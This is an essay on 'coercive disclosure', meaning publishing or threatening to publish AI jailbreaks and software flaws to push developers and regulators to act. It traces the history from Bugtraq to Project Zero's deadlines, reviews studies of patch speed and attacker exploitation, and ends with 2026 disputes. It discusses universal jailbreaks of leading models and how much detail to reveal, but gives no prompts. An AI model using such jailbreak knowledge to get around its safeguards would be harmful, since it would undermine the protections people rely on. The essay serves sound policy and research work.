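# The ethics of publishing AI flaws to force companies and regulators to act

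## What is coercive disclosure?

Coercive disclosure is publishing information about a flaw, or threatening to, in order to make it harder for a company or regulator to do nothing. For example, a researcher who finds a flaw in an AI model might post it on social media so that the developer has to fix it at once, rather than email the developer and wait for a fix.

People who find AI flaws sometimes report them privately to the developer and sometimes publish them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recount that Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, emailed the developer xAI (now SpaceXAI) in October 2025 about a way around its models' safeguards and received only an automated reply. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed twelve systems for reporting AI flaws and note that many flaws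 are instead posted on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. People in computer security have argued about this kind of publication for some thirty years, and much of the vocabulary comes from their field.

### The definition and the term

Coercive disclosure requires information about a flaw, even if only that the flaw exists. It also requires a target that could do something about the flaw, usually the developer and sometimes a regulator with power over the developer. The person disclosing must intend to influence the target's decision by making inaction worse for the target than acting, whether through bad press, lost customers, a lawsuit or an attack.

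The hard part of identifying coercive disclosure is establishing the finder's aim, because motives mix and outsiders mostly have to infer them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave give three reasons why a dissatisfied finder might publish, which are to get attention, to retaliate, or to force a rapid fix. Only the third is coercive disclosure, although a finder with any of these motives could publish the same text on the same website and do the same damage. One usable test is whether the finder would still have published if the target had already done what the finder wanted, since someone who only wanted a fix would have had little reason to.

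This report uses "coercive" as a description, though the word sounds like an accusation. Calling a disclosure coercive leaves open whether it was right. A newspaper that exposes a dangerous car part to bring about a recall also makes it harder for the company to do nothing, and few people would object.

"Coercive disclosure" is already an established term in another field. Riemer and Sobelman (2019), in *Coercive Disclosure*, use it to describe states publishing secret intelligence to put pressure on an adversary. In one of their cases, Benjamin Netanyahu, then Israel's prime minister, showed a map at the United Nations in September 2018 of three sites in Beirut where, he said, the armed group Hizballah was converting rockets into precision missiles. Hizballah emptied the sites within days but continued the project. Riemer and Sobelman argue that such a disclosure needs no explicit threat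 because it already signals what the discloser knows and might do next. In a later journal article, they add that the method can fail against an opponent that is determined or that public pressure does not hurt much.

That last point also applies to AI companies, some of which care more than others about their reputation for safety. The comparison is weaker on who bears the risk. A state that reveals intelligence endangers its own sources and methods, whereas a finder who publishes a flaw in a widely used model may endanger strangers.

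Writers on software and AI flaws have no settled name for coercive disclosure. *What is Vulnerability Coordination?*, from CERT/CC, the oldest body that coordinates the repair of software vulnerabilities, classifies disclosures by how much is published and when, not by motive. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) comes closer to naming the practice when it calls immediate publication of everything a "forcing function", though a blunt one. The similar-sounding legal term "compelled disclosure" means nearly the reverse. *Coercive Discovery and the First Amendment*, a UCLA Law Review comment, uses it for cases where a court or a subpoena forces someone to reveal information they would rather keep private.

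### Terms from AI and from computer security

Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw" broadly, as any condition or behaviour of an AI system that makes it possible to breach a written or unwritten policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. An incident is an event that has caused harm, loss or a breach of policy. A hazard is a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. Safety engineers prefer the word "hazard", while security professionals say "vulnerability" for much the same thing. A chatbot that gives burglary advice under the right prompting has a flaw, and that flaw is a hazard even if nobody has yet asked for the advice. If a burglar uses the advice, that is an incident. Because the policy may be unwritten, a finder and a developer can disagree about whether something is a flaw, and Longpre and colleagues accept that drawing the line takes a judgement about how AI systems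 ought to behave.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give that help anyway, and a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models tested. A finder may also stage a dangerous capability demonstration, a test or display meant to prove that a model can do something harmful, with or without a jailbreak.

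How useful a disclosure is to an attacker depends on its uplift, meaning how much more the attacker can do with the disclosed information or tool than with what was already available. A jailbreak that yields only what a library book contains may badly embarrass the developer but give attackers almost no uplift.

It also matters whether the developer can repair the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot recall or patch the copies, so pressure on the developer can change the next release but not the copies people already have. Transluce, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, singles out such models in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (August 2026) as a reason for withholding details that would mainly help malicious users.

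Several terms for disclosing flaws come from software security. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes known, or that attackers exploit, before the vendor has a fix. Proof-of-concept code is a working example that shows a flaw can be exploited. Full disclosure means publishing all the details immediately, whether or not a fix exists; CERT/CC notes that the vendor typically gets less than a day's warning or none. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. Many people call this "responsible disclosure", and the Internet Society's *Responsible Disclosure from a Collaborative Security Perspective* (2017) likens it to a social compact between those who find flaws and those who fix them. CERT/CC avoids the name as too vague, because telling a vendor about a flaw may not be enough to get users a fix.

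The embargo is the period of silence between reporting a flaw to the developer and publishing it. It usually lasts 90 days for software, while Transluce generally allows AI developers no more than 60 days for security flaws unless both sides agree to extend it. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the embargo as a courtesy to the vendor that should end immediately if attackers are found to be using the flaw. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract that forbids the finder to reveal what they found, sometimes permanently. Safe harbour is a developer's promise not to sue or ban researchers who test its system in good faith.

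### How disclosures differ

Finders can reveal very different amounts. The least they can reveal is that a flaw exists. In July 2025, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products, began a trial of doing this routinely. Announcing the trial for the team, Willis (2025) called it "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". About a week after reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires.

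A finder can reveal more by publishing a redacted demonstration, such as a screenshot of a model's answer with the prompt and dangerous passages hidden. A finder can also describe the general class of method, which shows both other researchers and attackers where to look. The most detailed disclosure is a working recipe, such as the full text of a jailbreak or proof-of-concept code.

Each step makes the finder's claim easier to check but also gives attackers more help. Anyone can assert that a model has a flaw. A redacted screenshot is better evidence, but a company can dispute what was redacted, and often a stranger can reproduce the result only with the recipe. A finder can partly avoid this tradeoff by giving the recipe to the developer and an outline to everyone else. Transluce reserves the right to do so, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to rewrite their NDAs in a similar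 way, so that researchers could describe their work at a high level after a fix or a reasonable delay while the full prompts and harmful outputs stay secret.

Disclosures also vary in how close they come to being a recipe for an attack. Google Project Zero (2019) argues that attackers would usually have to do substantial development work before they could use its proof-of-concept code.

A disclosure can put two kinds of pressure on its target, called here pressure by evidence and pressure by risk. This distinction is separate from how much the disclosure reveals. Pressure by evidence comes from embarrassment, lost customers or legal exposure once people know that a flaw exists. Pressure by risk comes from the danger that attackers will use the publication to harm other people before someone fixes the flaw. Any pressure that would remain if no attacker ever read the publication is pressure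 by evidence.

Disclosure often involves both evidence and risk, and the old argument over full disclosure did not separate them. In *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, Schneier recalls that advocates said companies would not fix their bugs unless someone called them out publicly, and companies replied that publication led attackers to exploit unpatched flaws. The advocates' point can rest entirely on evidence, while the companies' point is about risk, so both could be right about the same publication.

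Announcing that a flaw exists pressures vendors almost entirely through evidence. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure but worried that a notice that didn't indicate the flaw's severity could cause needless panic.

A threat to publish a flaw gives the company a chance to fix it first. Project Zero tells each vendor at the outset that the bug is "subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline". If the vendor ships a fix in time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days later, when many users have had a chance to install it. Publication without warning removes that chance, but it can still speed up the repair and affect how the company treats the next person who reports a flaw. CERT/CC observes that vendors who are hard to reach often become easier to reach after a flaw or two has been published without their involvement.

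Some cases fall in between. CERT/CC suggests that a finder whose vendor has stopped answering send the vendor a copy of the report a few days before publishing it. Transluce may give no notice to a developer that offers no safe harbour or has a pattern of retaliating against researchers.

Coordinated and coercive disclosure can overlap. CERT/CC acknowledges that coordinated disclosure may turn into full disclosure if the two sides cannot agree on a date, so a vendor that knows this negotiates under some pressure from the start. Whether a deadline is a threat in the moral sense is a separate question.

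Disclosures also differ in who receives them. Public disclosures reach customers and journalists, who can embarrass a company, but they also reach attackers. Giving a regulator complete instructions for exploiting a flaw carries far less risk of misuse, and the regulator may have stronger means of making a developer act. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that in 2026 an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch.

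Competitors are a more awkward audience because they may need the information but also gain when customers lose trust in a rival. A universal jailbreak can work on several companies' models, and Transluce allows for telling other developers who might have the same flaw. Schneier complains that Google benefits as a company when its Project Zero researchers publish flaws in other firms' products.

### Some invented cases

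Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak to a developer and hears nothing for six weeks. She writes again to say that in 30 days she will publicly announce that the jailbreak exists, with redacted screenshots and no prompts. This is coercive disclosure even if she never has to publish. She is threatening to inform the public after a deadline, and nearly all the pressure comes from the evidence that the flaw exists. Attackers would learn little from her announcement except that a search might succeed.

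A student finds the same jailbreak and posts the full text at midnight, without warning, adding that perhaps now somebody will fix it. This post is also coercive, but it contains instructions readers can use, and much of the pressure it creates comes from what they might do with them before morning. If the student had posted the same text to show off, it would have been just as dangerous but would not have been coercive disclosure, so the label does not measure harm.

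An employee of a rival company might send the recipe to a regulator, hoping to get the model suspended. Few attackers are likely to see the recipe, but the disclosure is still coercive because the employee wants to make it harder for the regulator to leave the model on the market. The employee's commercial motive is a reason for the regulator to check the claim carefully, though the claim may still be true.

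Most published AI safety research is not coercive disclosure. A typical paper measures how often a failure occurs, explains why it occurs or proposes a defence. The researchers would have published it just as readily if every developer had already fixed the problem. The paper may bring a company bad press, but they did not publish it for that purpose.

Some of the more careful organisations have disclosure policies that are hard to classify as coercive or not. Transluce lists developers' accountability, their incentives to fix problems and the freedom to publish research among the purposes of its policy. Willis said Project Zero's early notices were mainly meant to alert companies that build on a vendor's product and must pass its fixes on to users. Schneier saw the same notices as a way to put pressure on vendors, and both descriptions seem accurate. When a policy has several aims, asking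 how much of the pressure depends on danger to other people is more useful than arguing over whether the whole policy counts as coercive disclosure.

Coercive disclosure is when someone who has found a flaw in an AI model publishes it, or threatens to, to force a developer or regulator to act. The question of when this is justified is partly factual: whether the pressure produces fixes, how much disclosure helps attackers in the meantime, and what other finders and companies learn from the example. It is also a moral question about how much danger a person may create for strangers to get a flaw fixed that might also have endangered them.

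## How did computer security come to use publication as pressure?

Computer security researchers began publishing software flaws in the 1990s because private reports had so often failed to get them fixed. Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, recalls that people who found a flaw used to tell the vendor quietly and wait. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, now CERT/CC, which would check the flaw, alert the vendor and publish the details once there was a fix. If the vendor never fixed the flaw, CERT therefore never published it. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened or smeared researchers who mentioned them in public, even those who left out the details.

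In *Debating Full Disclosure* (2007), Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who then ran technology at a security company, blamed economics for vendors' failure to fix flaws. He argued that a flaw mostly hurts the people who use the software, so the company that wrote it loses little by leaving it unfixed and tends to treat it as a public relations problem. Anyone who wants a patch has to make that problem worse. Schneier recalls that researchers first sent details to vendors, who ignored them. Researchers then announced that flaws existed but withheld the details, and vendors called the flaws theoretical. He says companies started fixing flaws only when researchers published the full details.

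In 2001, the security researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in HDCP, Intel's system for encrypting video. He withheld the details for fear of prosecution under US copyright law, and Intel dismissed the flaw as theoretical.

If Schneier is right, using evidence to pressure vendors worked badly in those years because only a working exploit could settle the argument, and the exploit also gave attackers a tool. But Schneier was a party to the dispute, and he gives no figures for how quickly vendors fixed flaws before and after researchers began to publish.

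### Bugtraq and the first dispute

Much of the publishing happened on Bugtraq, a mailing list that started in 1993 for open discussion of security flaws. Rauch, a founder of the company that ran the list, defended it in 1999 in *The Future of Vulnerability Disclosure?*. He wrote that full disclosure was meant to tell administrators enough to judge their own risk and act on it, not to embarrass vendors. Subscribers often posted their own patches and workarounds, and many told the vendor about a flaw before posting it.

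In November 1994, people in computer security were already arguing about whether publishing flaws led to faster fixes. One participant wrote that the biggest advantage of publication was getting a good patch out faster. Gene Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, replied that he had seen no evidence of this. It seemed to him, from talking with people at computer companies, that disclosure at most made the companies release fixes with less testing. He asked for verifiable evidence that it produced good patches sooner.

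der Mouse (1994), in *full disclosure*, a subscriber who posted under that name, replied that asking vendors' staff was bound to give a one-sided view. But der Mouse's main point was a different one. One of the machines in question ran NetBSD, a free operating system with no vendor behind it, and another ran an old release because there was no money to upgrade. With nobody else to repair them, der Mouse needed the published details even to know whether they were vulnerable.

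This is a good reason to publish, but it has nothing to do with coercion, since der Mouse would have wanted the details even if no vendor felt pressured. It also did not answer Spafford's question, and researchers did not begin to measure how publication affected patching until the following decade.

### The case against arming attackers

By 2000 some security professionals had turned against full disclosure. Marcus Ranum, a designer of firewalls, said in a keynote at the Black Hat conference that year that full disclosure had created armies of would-be hackers and done nothing for security. Heiser (2001) took up the attack in a magazine column headlined "Full Disclosure? Full Complicity!" He wrote that hacking had always involved a few experts who discovered flaws, a larger group of programmers who turned them into tools, and a crowd with no special skill who used the tools. Security professionals,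 he argued, were now doing the first two jobs for the crowd and building their reputations on it. He suspected that total secrecy was also very costly, and complained that neither side had done the economic research that might settle the matter.

The critics' best figures came from Brian Martin, a security engineer who only partly agreed with them and who worked on Attrition, an archive of defaced web pages. His *A Note on Security Disclosures* (USENIX, 2000) examined eight flaws for which people had published exploit code between January 1999 and August 2000, and found that the number of defacements per day tended to rise after publication. The clearest case was in the summer of 2000, after people published simple exploits for two Unix programs. Defacements of Linux machines rose while those of Windows NT machines dipped, and groups that had specialised in Windows began attacking Linux.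 A general growth in vandalism would not explain why the vandals changed targets at that time.

Martin chose his cases, and in some of them the large rise came months after publication. He attributed this delay to early versions of the exploits being hard to run. His archive also recorded only attacks that people wanted others to see. He pointed out that hackers with an unpublished exploit avoid defacing anything because they do not want the flaw found, and that some of these exploits circulate privately for up to a year. He thought a dozen people quietly using one for that long could do more harm than a few dozen defacements, which is plausible, but he had no numbers for it. The magazine's editor added that attackers had broken into his home systems within two hours of another exploit being published, so a fix within four hours came too late.

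In *It's Time to End Information Anarchy*, Scott Culp (2001), who managed Microsoft's Security Response Center, listed five computer worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that had caused billions of dollars of damage within a year. Each exploited flaws for which step-by-step instructions were already widely available, and some reused published code down to the file names. Culp argued that administrators did not need those instructions, because a patch works whether or not the person installing it understands the flaw. Fear had not made people install patches either. Vendors had released the fixes as much as a year before the worms struck, but few customers had applied them. He wanted researchers to work with the vendor and then publish what a flaw affected and how to protect against it, without explaining how to exploit it.

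The strongest point in Culp's essay is the one about existing patches, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he wanted. Once a vendor has released a fix, publishing exploit code can no longer pressure the vendor to write one, and it endangers customers who have not installed the fix. That is a serious objection to publishing working code at that stage, but it does little to show whether vendors would have written the patches without the fear of publication.

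Schneier replied that Culp had asked researchers for silence without promising prompt repairs in return. But he conceded that distributing easy-to-use exploits was irresponsible and possibly criminal. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, such as air traffic control, and wanted researchers to give vendors a few weeks' notice and then publish on the date they had set. He still insisted on publishing demonstration code, because without it vendors could deny the flaw and nobody could check that a patch worked.

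### Firesheep

In 2010 two developers tried to force a repair by releasing the kind of easy-to-use tool that Culp and Schneier had both condemned. Prince (2010) reported in *Firefox Firesheep Extension Exposes Dangers of Lack of Encryption* that Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher unveiled Firesheep on 24 October at the ToorCon security conference in San Diego. The Firefox add-on let a person on an open wireless network take over the Facebook or Twitter accounts of others on the same network. Many sites at the time encrypted the login page but not the pages after it.

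Butler complained that experts had discussed this problem at great length while very popular websites kept ignoring the only effective fix, encrypting everything. Krebs on Security (2010) quoted a researcher who agreed that the tool did nothing new, because people had been discussing such attacks since at least 2003.

Firesheep made an existing attack much easier for unskilled people, though it helped skilled attackers very little. Fratto (2010) writes in *Releasing Firesheep* that he downloaded and installed the tool in three minutes, then took over his wife's Facebook session. He agreed with the intention behind the release but thought the release itself was wrong. The people exposed were ordinary users in cafés and airports. Some could protect themselves with another browser add-on that requested encrypted pages, but it worked only on sites that offered them.

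Facebook began letting users switch on encryption for the whole site on 26 January 2011, three months after the release, and Twitter followed on 15 March. Both left the setting off by default. Twitter turned it on for everyone in February 2012, and Facebook finished doing so in July 2013.

Firesheep was probably one cause among several. Google had already made encryption the default in Gmail in January 2010, and in January 2011 Facebook was also dealing with the mass theft of its Tunisian users' passwords. The timing suggests that Firesheep led sites to offer optional encryption sooner. It is much weaker evidence that the tool sped up encryption by default, which took up to three years and mattered more because most people never change a setting. Hijackings of this kind left little trace, so it is hard to know how much the tool's release harmed the people whose accounts strangers took over.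 Butler and Gallagher could have demonstrated the tool on stage without releasing it. That would have been far safer, though seven years of talk had persuaded few sites to act.

### "Responsible" disclosure and the deadline

Most of the field had by then settled on giving vendors time to fix a flaw while keeping the option to publish it. CERT had stopped waiting indefinitely for vendors. By 2001 it gave them 45 days, which is still its default, and then published with or without a patch. It told paying subscribers immediately, an arrangement Schneier disliked because it created a privileged group of insiders. Microsoft was proposing 30 days of secrecy and had begun to organise a coalition of companies around Culp's ideas.

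Software companies and some researchers called this kind of arrangement "responsible disclosure". Schneier came to approve of it because he thought threatening to publish works almost as well as publishing. But he thought it would keep working only as long as full disclosure remained the threat. A commenter on his 2007 essay, using the name "nedu", argued that once everybody calls waiting responsible, someone who carries out the threat looks irresponsible, perhaps to a judge as well, and vendors have less reason to fear it.

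In June 2010, Tavis Ormandy, a Google engineer, published a Windows flaw five days after telling Microsoft about it. The next month, members of Google's security team publicly criticised the term "responsible disclosure", objecting that it let a vendor leave a flaw open for years while any finder who lost patience took the blame. They proposed 60 days as a reasonable limit for serious flaws. That same week, Microsoft dropped the word "responsible" in favour of "coordinated vulnerability disclosure". The new term no longer implied that finders who published early were irresponsible, but it didn't settle who should choose the publication date, because Microsoft still expected finders to wait for its fix unless attacks had begun.

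Google's researchers say that for over a decade they let vendors decide how long to wait before a flaw was published. According to Google Project Zero, many fixes took more than six months and some never came. When Google set up the Project Zero team in 2014, it set the limit at 90 days. Google and Microsoft argued in 2015 over how rigid this rule was, a dispute that Tech Brew's *The Mythos black box opens* still mentioned in 2026. In February 2015 Project Zero began to allow up to 14 extra days if a patch was nearly ready. One vendor's monthly patch had been due two days after the deadline, and publishing in between had done little to help anyone.

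From then until July 2025, Google Project Zero counted 1,927 reports under the 90-day rule. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them in time, about 85%, and another 238 within the grace period. The team published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a patch. Over its whole history it published 95 of 2,131 without a patch, so before the grace period it did so for 35 of 204, or roughly one in six. The extra two weeks seem to have prevented many publications without a patch, although vendors may also have been getting used to the deadline.

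The 3% makes vendors look slightly better than they were, because it leaves out reports they declined to act on, which the team marks "WontFix" and publishes. The figures also come from a well-known team at Google. Project Zero itself understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of those that came without a deadline, and a student who reported the same flaw with the same 90-day deadline might get a slower response.

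A deadline puts pressure on vendors if they believe it will be enforced, so Project Zero has rarely made exceptions. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, for which it allowed 216 days. The early notices that Willis announced in 2025 also rely on Project Zero's reputation for enforcing deadlines. They contain no more than the announcements that vendors dismissed as theoretical in the 1990s, but vendors now know that Project Zero will publish the proof within months.

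### Shorter deadlines in 2026

A 90-day embargo makes sense if a flaw is likely to stay secret for 90 days. By 2026, AI systems were finding flaws so quickly that several organisations no longer thought a flaw was likely to stay secret that long.

On 13 November, Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero was replacing its policy. She wrote that AI had made attackers more likely to find the same flaw independently and had let them work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The team was also reporting several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it could no longer negotiate over each one.

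Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Google Project Zero now publishes the details of a flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has released a patch. The limit is currently 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028. Previously, the team waited 30 days after a timely patch before publishing. While the limit is 90 days, the change gives vendors that patch early more time before publication and those that patch late less. If a vendor patched on day 47, the details would have come out on day 77 and now come out on day 90. If it patched on day 90, they would have come out on day 120 and now come out the same day as the patch.

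The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, went further and gave up secrecy for a whole class of flaws. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, argued in May 2026 that a bug somebody finds with ordinary AI tools is by definition not secret. A senior colleague, Greg Kroah-Hartman, agreed, saying that the team had been receiving large numbers of duplicate reports. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* tells anyone who used AI to find a bug to treat it as public. While drafting the rules, Tarreau (2026) wrote in *Documentation*, an email to the other developers, that reporters should still send working reproductions of a bug to the maintainers privately, so the rule stops short of full disclosure. The rule is not coercive either, because the people who have to fix the bugs wrote it themselves to cope with the number of reports.

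Linux developers would keep a flaw quiet by publishing the fix without saying why it mattered. *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (Kaufman, 2026) describes a case in which a developer did this and explained the risk only to a closed list of security engineers. Someone else noticed the change, understood it and publicly explained what it fixed, which ended the embargo. In an exchange quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Ruano Rincón, 2026), Willy Tarreau said he had predicted the death of embargoes and now removed unneeded details from the notes on his fixes before releasing them. Yves-Alexis Perez answered that this also hides important fixes from people who build on the software.

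GNOME (2026), a project that makes desktop software for Linux, called the kernel's rule "pretty extreme" and unkind to maintainers, but cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for reports from 1 August onward. It had found that its maintainers either fixed a flaw within about three weeks or did not fix it at all, so the rest of the 90 days was wasted. After publication, outside contributors sometimes wrote the missing fix, so disclosure helped by recruiting people willing to do the work, without needing to shame the maintainers.

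Not everyone has changed their approach to disclosure. Microsoft reaffirmed its support for coordinated disclosure in 2026 during a dispute with a researcher who had posted Windows zero-days, according to CPO Magazine's *Microsoft Doubles Down on Opposition to Public Disclosure*.

Anthropic's Claude models have found thousands of flaws in other people's software. The company's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the wait before it publishes such flaws from 90 days to 30 for serious ones and 45 for the rest, starting on 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can ask for 14 more days, under *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, and flaws already under attack have a seven-day limit. Anthropic also admitted that it had not published some serious flaws when its existing deadline passed, and gave their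 maintainers another 30 days.

By 2 November Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. The true rate of repair may be higher, because patches lag behind reports and outside reviewers had checked fewer than half of the reports. Still, many of the recipients are volunteers, and a volunteer with a hundred unread reports is in a different position from the vendors Schneier criticized, who had the staff to fix their flaws but preferred not to. Anthropic acknowledges that shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and says it will suggest patches where it can and agree on a pace with each project before sending it a large batch of reports.

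## Does publishing a flaw get it fixed sooner, and who bears the cost?

Publishing a flaw probably does make vendors fix it sooner, though the best evidence is about twenty years old and doesn't cover the quality of the fixes. Gene Spafford asked for such evidence in 1994, but researchers didn't produce it until 2006. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. They estimated that publishing a flaw before a patch existed made vendors 137% more likely to patch it, and that instant publication brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

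The journal version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010), states that disclosure raises the "instantaneous probability" of a patch by nearly two and a half times. This quantity, which statisticians call the hazard, is the chance that a vendor releases a patch at a given moment if it has not already done so. The figure is probably the 137% estimate in another form, since a 137% increase multiplies the hazard by 2.37.

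The figure of 2.37 refers to the chance of a patch on any given day, not to the number of flaws that eventually get one. If a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day, users wait about 100 days on average. If publication raises that chance to 2.37%, the average wait falls to about 42 days. This is only an illustration, because a real vendor's chance changes from day to day.

Arora and colleagues found consistent results in a second, public dataset. They also found that vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. In the earlier version, they suggested that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and gave them useful analysis of each flaw. If so, a stranger who posts a flaw online should expect a smaller effect than CERT/CC got.

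### A reanalysis that points the other way

In *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog Shape of Code, Derek Jones reanalysed data the team had released. He describes the data as coming from the US National Vulnerability Database for 2001 to 2003, so he may have used the team's second dataset rather than the one behind their main estimate. Contrary to the team's finding, his first graph showed that published flaws stayed unpatched for longer than flaws only the vendor knew about.

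Jones suspected that finders tended to report the most severe flaws privately and that vendors fixed severe flaws first, which would make private reporting look faster than it was. Using a model that accounted for severity, year and type of vendor, he concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer on average, which would put him back in agreement with Arora and colleagues.

However, Jones appears to have read his model backwards. A Cox model estimates the hazard, here the rate at which flaws are patched, so a positive coefficient means that patches come sooner. His coefficients for private reporting average out to a hazard about 35% higher, which means vendors patched privately reported flaws faster. The positive coefficients for severe flaws and open-source vendors support this reading. If a positive coefficient meant a longer wait, vendors would be slower to fix severe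 flaws, contrary to Jones's explanation of his graph, and open-source vendors would be slower than others, contrary to what Arora and colleagues found.

With the sign corrected, the model's coefficients imply that, for a flaw of average severity, vendors patched privately reported flaws at about 2.8 times the rate of published ones in 2001 and 1.4 times in 2002, but only 0.7 times in 2003. It is hard to believe that the effect of publication changed that much in two years. Jones calls the model's fit very poor, describes his averaging as "hand waving" and gives no margins of error, so the model is weak evidence for either side.

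The two analyses can disagree because nobody randomly assigns which flaws get published. Finders may publish mainly when a vendor is slow, which would fill the published group with slow vendors. Public databases also omit flaws that were reported privately but never patched or published, so the worst failures of private reporting are missing. Both problems make publication look less effective than it is. The bias can also run the other way, because a finder who knows that a patch is nearly ready may choose that moment to publish, and the publication then seems to have caused the patch.

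The estimate from Arora and colleagues deserves more weight because it draws on two sources and held up when checked against other data. But it does not separate bare announcements from the release of working exploit code, so it cannot show whether vendors acted because customers knew about the flaw or because attackers did.

Vendors also patch faster under legislative pressure, according to *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities* (Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues, 2012). The study used data on patching times from the National Vulnerability Database, the US government's computer emergency team and vendors' websites. The researchers concluded that regulation could be an important tool. They also found that vendors were quicker to fix flaws that let attackers read or alter data than flaws that let them knock a system offline.

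A law like the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act puts pressure on vendors without helping attackers, but such laws are slow to pass and may not require a fix. Jerry Gamblin, a security researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*, thinks the Act may settle the argument over deadlines. However, the 72-hour limit he cites is for notification, so a vendor can meet it without having a fix.

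### What attackers do with a published flaw

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that attackers exploit secret flaws, and that these attacks slowly increase until publication. This fits Brian Martin's suspicion in 2000 that unpublished exploits circulate for months and do unrecorded damage. Secrecy is therefore harder to justify than it would be if attacks began only after publication.

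The study compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with a patch. On average, the patched flaws attracted the most attacks, probably because a patch shows attackers what was wrong and many users are slow to install it. Attacks spiked and then gradually declined when a vendor patched a secret flaw, but fell and then slowly rose again when the flaw was already public.

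The result most favourable to publication is that attacks on formerly secret flaws fell rapidly after the flaws were published. Users may have protected themselves with workarounds, or attackers may have moved on to something else. However, attacks could have jumped on the day of publication before falling, so the finding does not show that publishing was harmless.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham compared full disclosure of security flaws with limited disclosure. Full disclosure made a first attack more likely and made attacks spread faster and reach more targets. The total volume of attacks did not change, but they came earlier in the life of the flaw.

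Even if the total number of attacks stays the same, earlier attacks are usually worse for users. In the first week, few people have installed a patch, and there may not be one to install. The same attack a year later would often fail. Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure helped attackers more when people were reporting many flaws, perhaps because attackers choose times when security staff are stretched. That is worrying in 2026, because AI tools are producing thousands of flaw reports.

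In the most recent of these studies, the security company Kenna Security and the research firm Cyentia Institute analysed 473 flaws that attackers had exploited. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that in about a third of cases someone published exploit code before there was a patch, and that attackers then got an average head start of 47 days.

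The article also reports that early release of exploit code created no sense of urgency among companies. This is compatible with the findings of Arora and colleagues, who studied the vendors that write patches, whereas Kenna and Cyentia studied the organisations that install them. Security teams took longer to deal with a flaw if the exploit had come out before the patch, even once they had the patch. Publication could therefore make vendors hurry but not their customers, and much of the benefit of an earlier patch would then be lost.

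Kenna and Cyentia looked only at flaws that attackers had exploited, so their figures don't measure how often published code leads to an attack. They also suggest that code and attacks may be linked partly because antivirus companies use published code to recognise exploits, and so detect attacks that were already happening. Only 6% of the exploits turned up at more than 1% of organisations.

The 29 days that users gain from a faster patch can't be meaningfully subtracted from the 47 days that attackers gain from early code, because the two numbers measure different things and come from different flaws in different periods. A better comparison uses rates. The harm users suffer before a patch exists depends on how long they wait and how often attackers strike in the meantime. If publication cuts the average wait to 42% of what it was, as in the earlier example, it reduces this harm only if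 it raises the rate of attack to less than 2.37 times its previous level.

That condition seems easy to meet for a notice that merely says a flaw exists, but it may well fail for easy-to-use exploit code, especially if hardly anyone was attacking the flaw before. The comparison also leaves out what happens after the patch is released, when attackers still have the code and many users' systems still have the flaw. None of these studies measured both the vendor's speed and the attackers' speed for the same set of flaws.

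### Nightmare Eclipse and Microsoft

A recent dispute shows how these effects can occur together. On 2 April 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published an unpatched flaw in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. By late May, the researcher had published five more flaws in Microsoft products. According to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases 'never justifiable' as researcher threatens to drop more*, the researcher posted each one with working exploit code on GitHub, a code-sharing site that Microsoft owns. Microsoft (2026) said that nobody had shared the details with it beforehand.

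Attackers used all three April flaws in real intrusions, and CyberScoop reports that they did so before Microsoft had patched them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added all three to its catalogue of flaws with confirmed attacks, but the entries don't include the number of victims.

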